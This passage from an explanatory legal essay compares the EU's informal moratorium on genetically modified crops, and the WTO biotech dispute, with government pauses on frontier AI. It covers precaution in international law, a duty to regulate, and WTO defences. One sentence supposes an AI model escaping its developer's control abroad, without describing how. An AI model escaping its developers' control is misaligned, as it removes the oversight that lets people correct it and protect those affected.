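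Members can solve this more simply among themselves by promising in the treaty not to bring WTO cases against restrictions it requires. The promise should be explicit, because the Biosafety Protocol left its relationship to trade law unclear and the EU gained nothing from the protocol in the biotech dispute.

### Do governments have a duty to regulate AI?

A duty that bound every country, including those that had signed no treaty, would avoid the problem of countries staying outside an agreement. Druzin and colleagues, who teach law in Hong Kong, argue that such a duty already exists. They consider precaution a general principle of international law and think the possibility of human extinction from AI easily meets its threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They say the human right to life then requires governments to act against the threat, even though its probability is unknown.

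They use the law on modified crops as a model, citing the Biosafety Protocol and Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement as evidence that precaution has spread from environmental protection to health and new technologies. They also rely on rulings by other courts. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that governments sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" when the evidence is insufficient. In 2024 the tribunal said that governments must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

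Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that *EC–Biotech* counts against their argument, because the panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. The later opinions weaken that point, but they concern the sea, and Druzin and colleagues accept that what precaution requires of governments remains unclear. The United States could also argue that it has objected to the principle since the hormones dispute of the 1990s. A country that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can claim that the rule does not bind it.

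Even if the duty exists, it does not require a ban. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in 2009 for failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and inform the public of them. A government could meet a similar duty on AI with compulsory testing, licences or a pause. The two-year pause would fit this duty well, since the government assesses the danger and publishes the result. Under the silent halt, officials would neither assess the models nor tell anyone why they had stopped, so it would be a poor fit.

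At the WTO, the duty would probably have only a modest effect. It could support a cautious reading of a vague word such as "necessary". But the Appellate Body has said that precaution does not excuse a breach of the SPS Agreement, and a panel would probably treat the other agreements the same way.

### How far the comparison holds

The most important difference between crops and AI is that the EU's own scientists had cleared many of the crops, while no body with comparable authority has found frontier AI models safe. A regulator that delays a licence for such a model may really be trying to find out whether it is dangerous, which the EU could not say about the oilseed rape that France held up. But if the regulator's own testers approved a model and officials then did not act on the application, the biotech ruling would fit almost exactly.

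The harm feared from AI is also larger and harder to reverse. Some people fear that AI could end human civilisation, which nobody in the biotech dispute claimed about the crops. The Appellate Body has told panels to remember that governments tend to act cautiously when lives are at risk, whereas the biotech panel's experts did not regard the crops as an imminent danger. Harm from crops can still be hard to reverse, since pollen and seeds cross borders and a plant that has spread in the wild may be impossible to remove.

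AI's potential to cause harm across borders does not always help a government defend a pause. A country that bans a poisonous food removes the danger to its citizens. A ban on a foreign AI model protects them from what users in their own country might do with it, but not from a model that escapes its developer's control abroad. An exporter could therefore argue that the ban contributes little to its purpose. The government's best reply comes from a 2007 ruling on Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, in which the Appellate Body recognised that a complex problem may require several measures and that the effects of some, such as those against global warming, may take time to appear. The reply would be stronger if other countries were pausing too, and a treaty would help most by getting them to do so.

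The treaties also differ, so the ruling's exact tests will rarely apply to AI, but its reasoning about how officials behave is easier to transfer. A government under pressure from a worried public and a powerful industry may find it convenient to quietly stop making decisions. It can then tell the public that nothing dangerous is being approved, while assuring companies that it hasn't imposed a ban.

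The conditions for ending an AI halt could also shift, as they did for crops. In 1999 governments wanted new safety rules. When the EU adopted its directive, an article in Just Food, a food-industry news site, said that the law was a major advance in some areas but did not justify lifting the halt. Labelling and traceability came next, and some governments wanted more even after that. Supporters of an AI pause might begin by asking for a safety law, then for scientific agreement, and then for governments to deal with unemployment before development resumed. Each demand might be reasonable, but a company that had met the first would still have no decision.

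The crop campaign is therefore both a model and a warning for people who want to stop AI. Its supporters held up a technology across the EU for years without passing a ban. In 1999, edie's *Commission challenges the GMO Moratorium* reported that Ritt Bjerregaard, then the environment commissioner, planned to ask national experts to approve two types of oilseed rape and a fodder beet, in defiance of the governments' declarations. The EU still approved no new product until 2004. But while the halt was easy to start because it was informal, this also meant that the EU's lawyers had no law, assessment or stated reason to defend.
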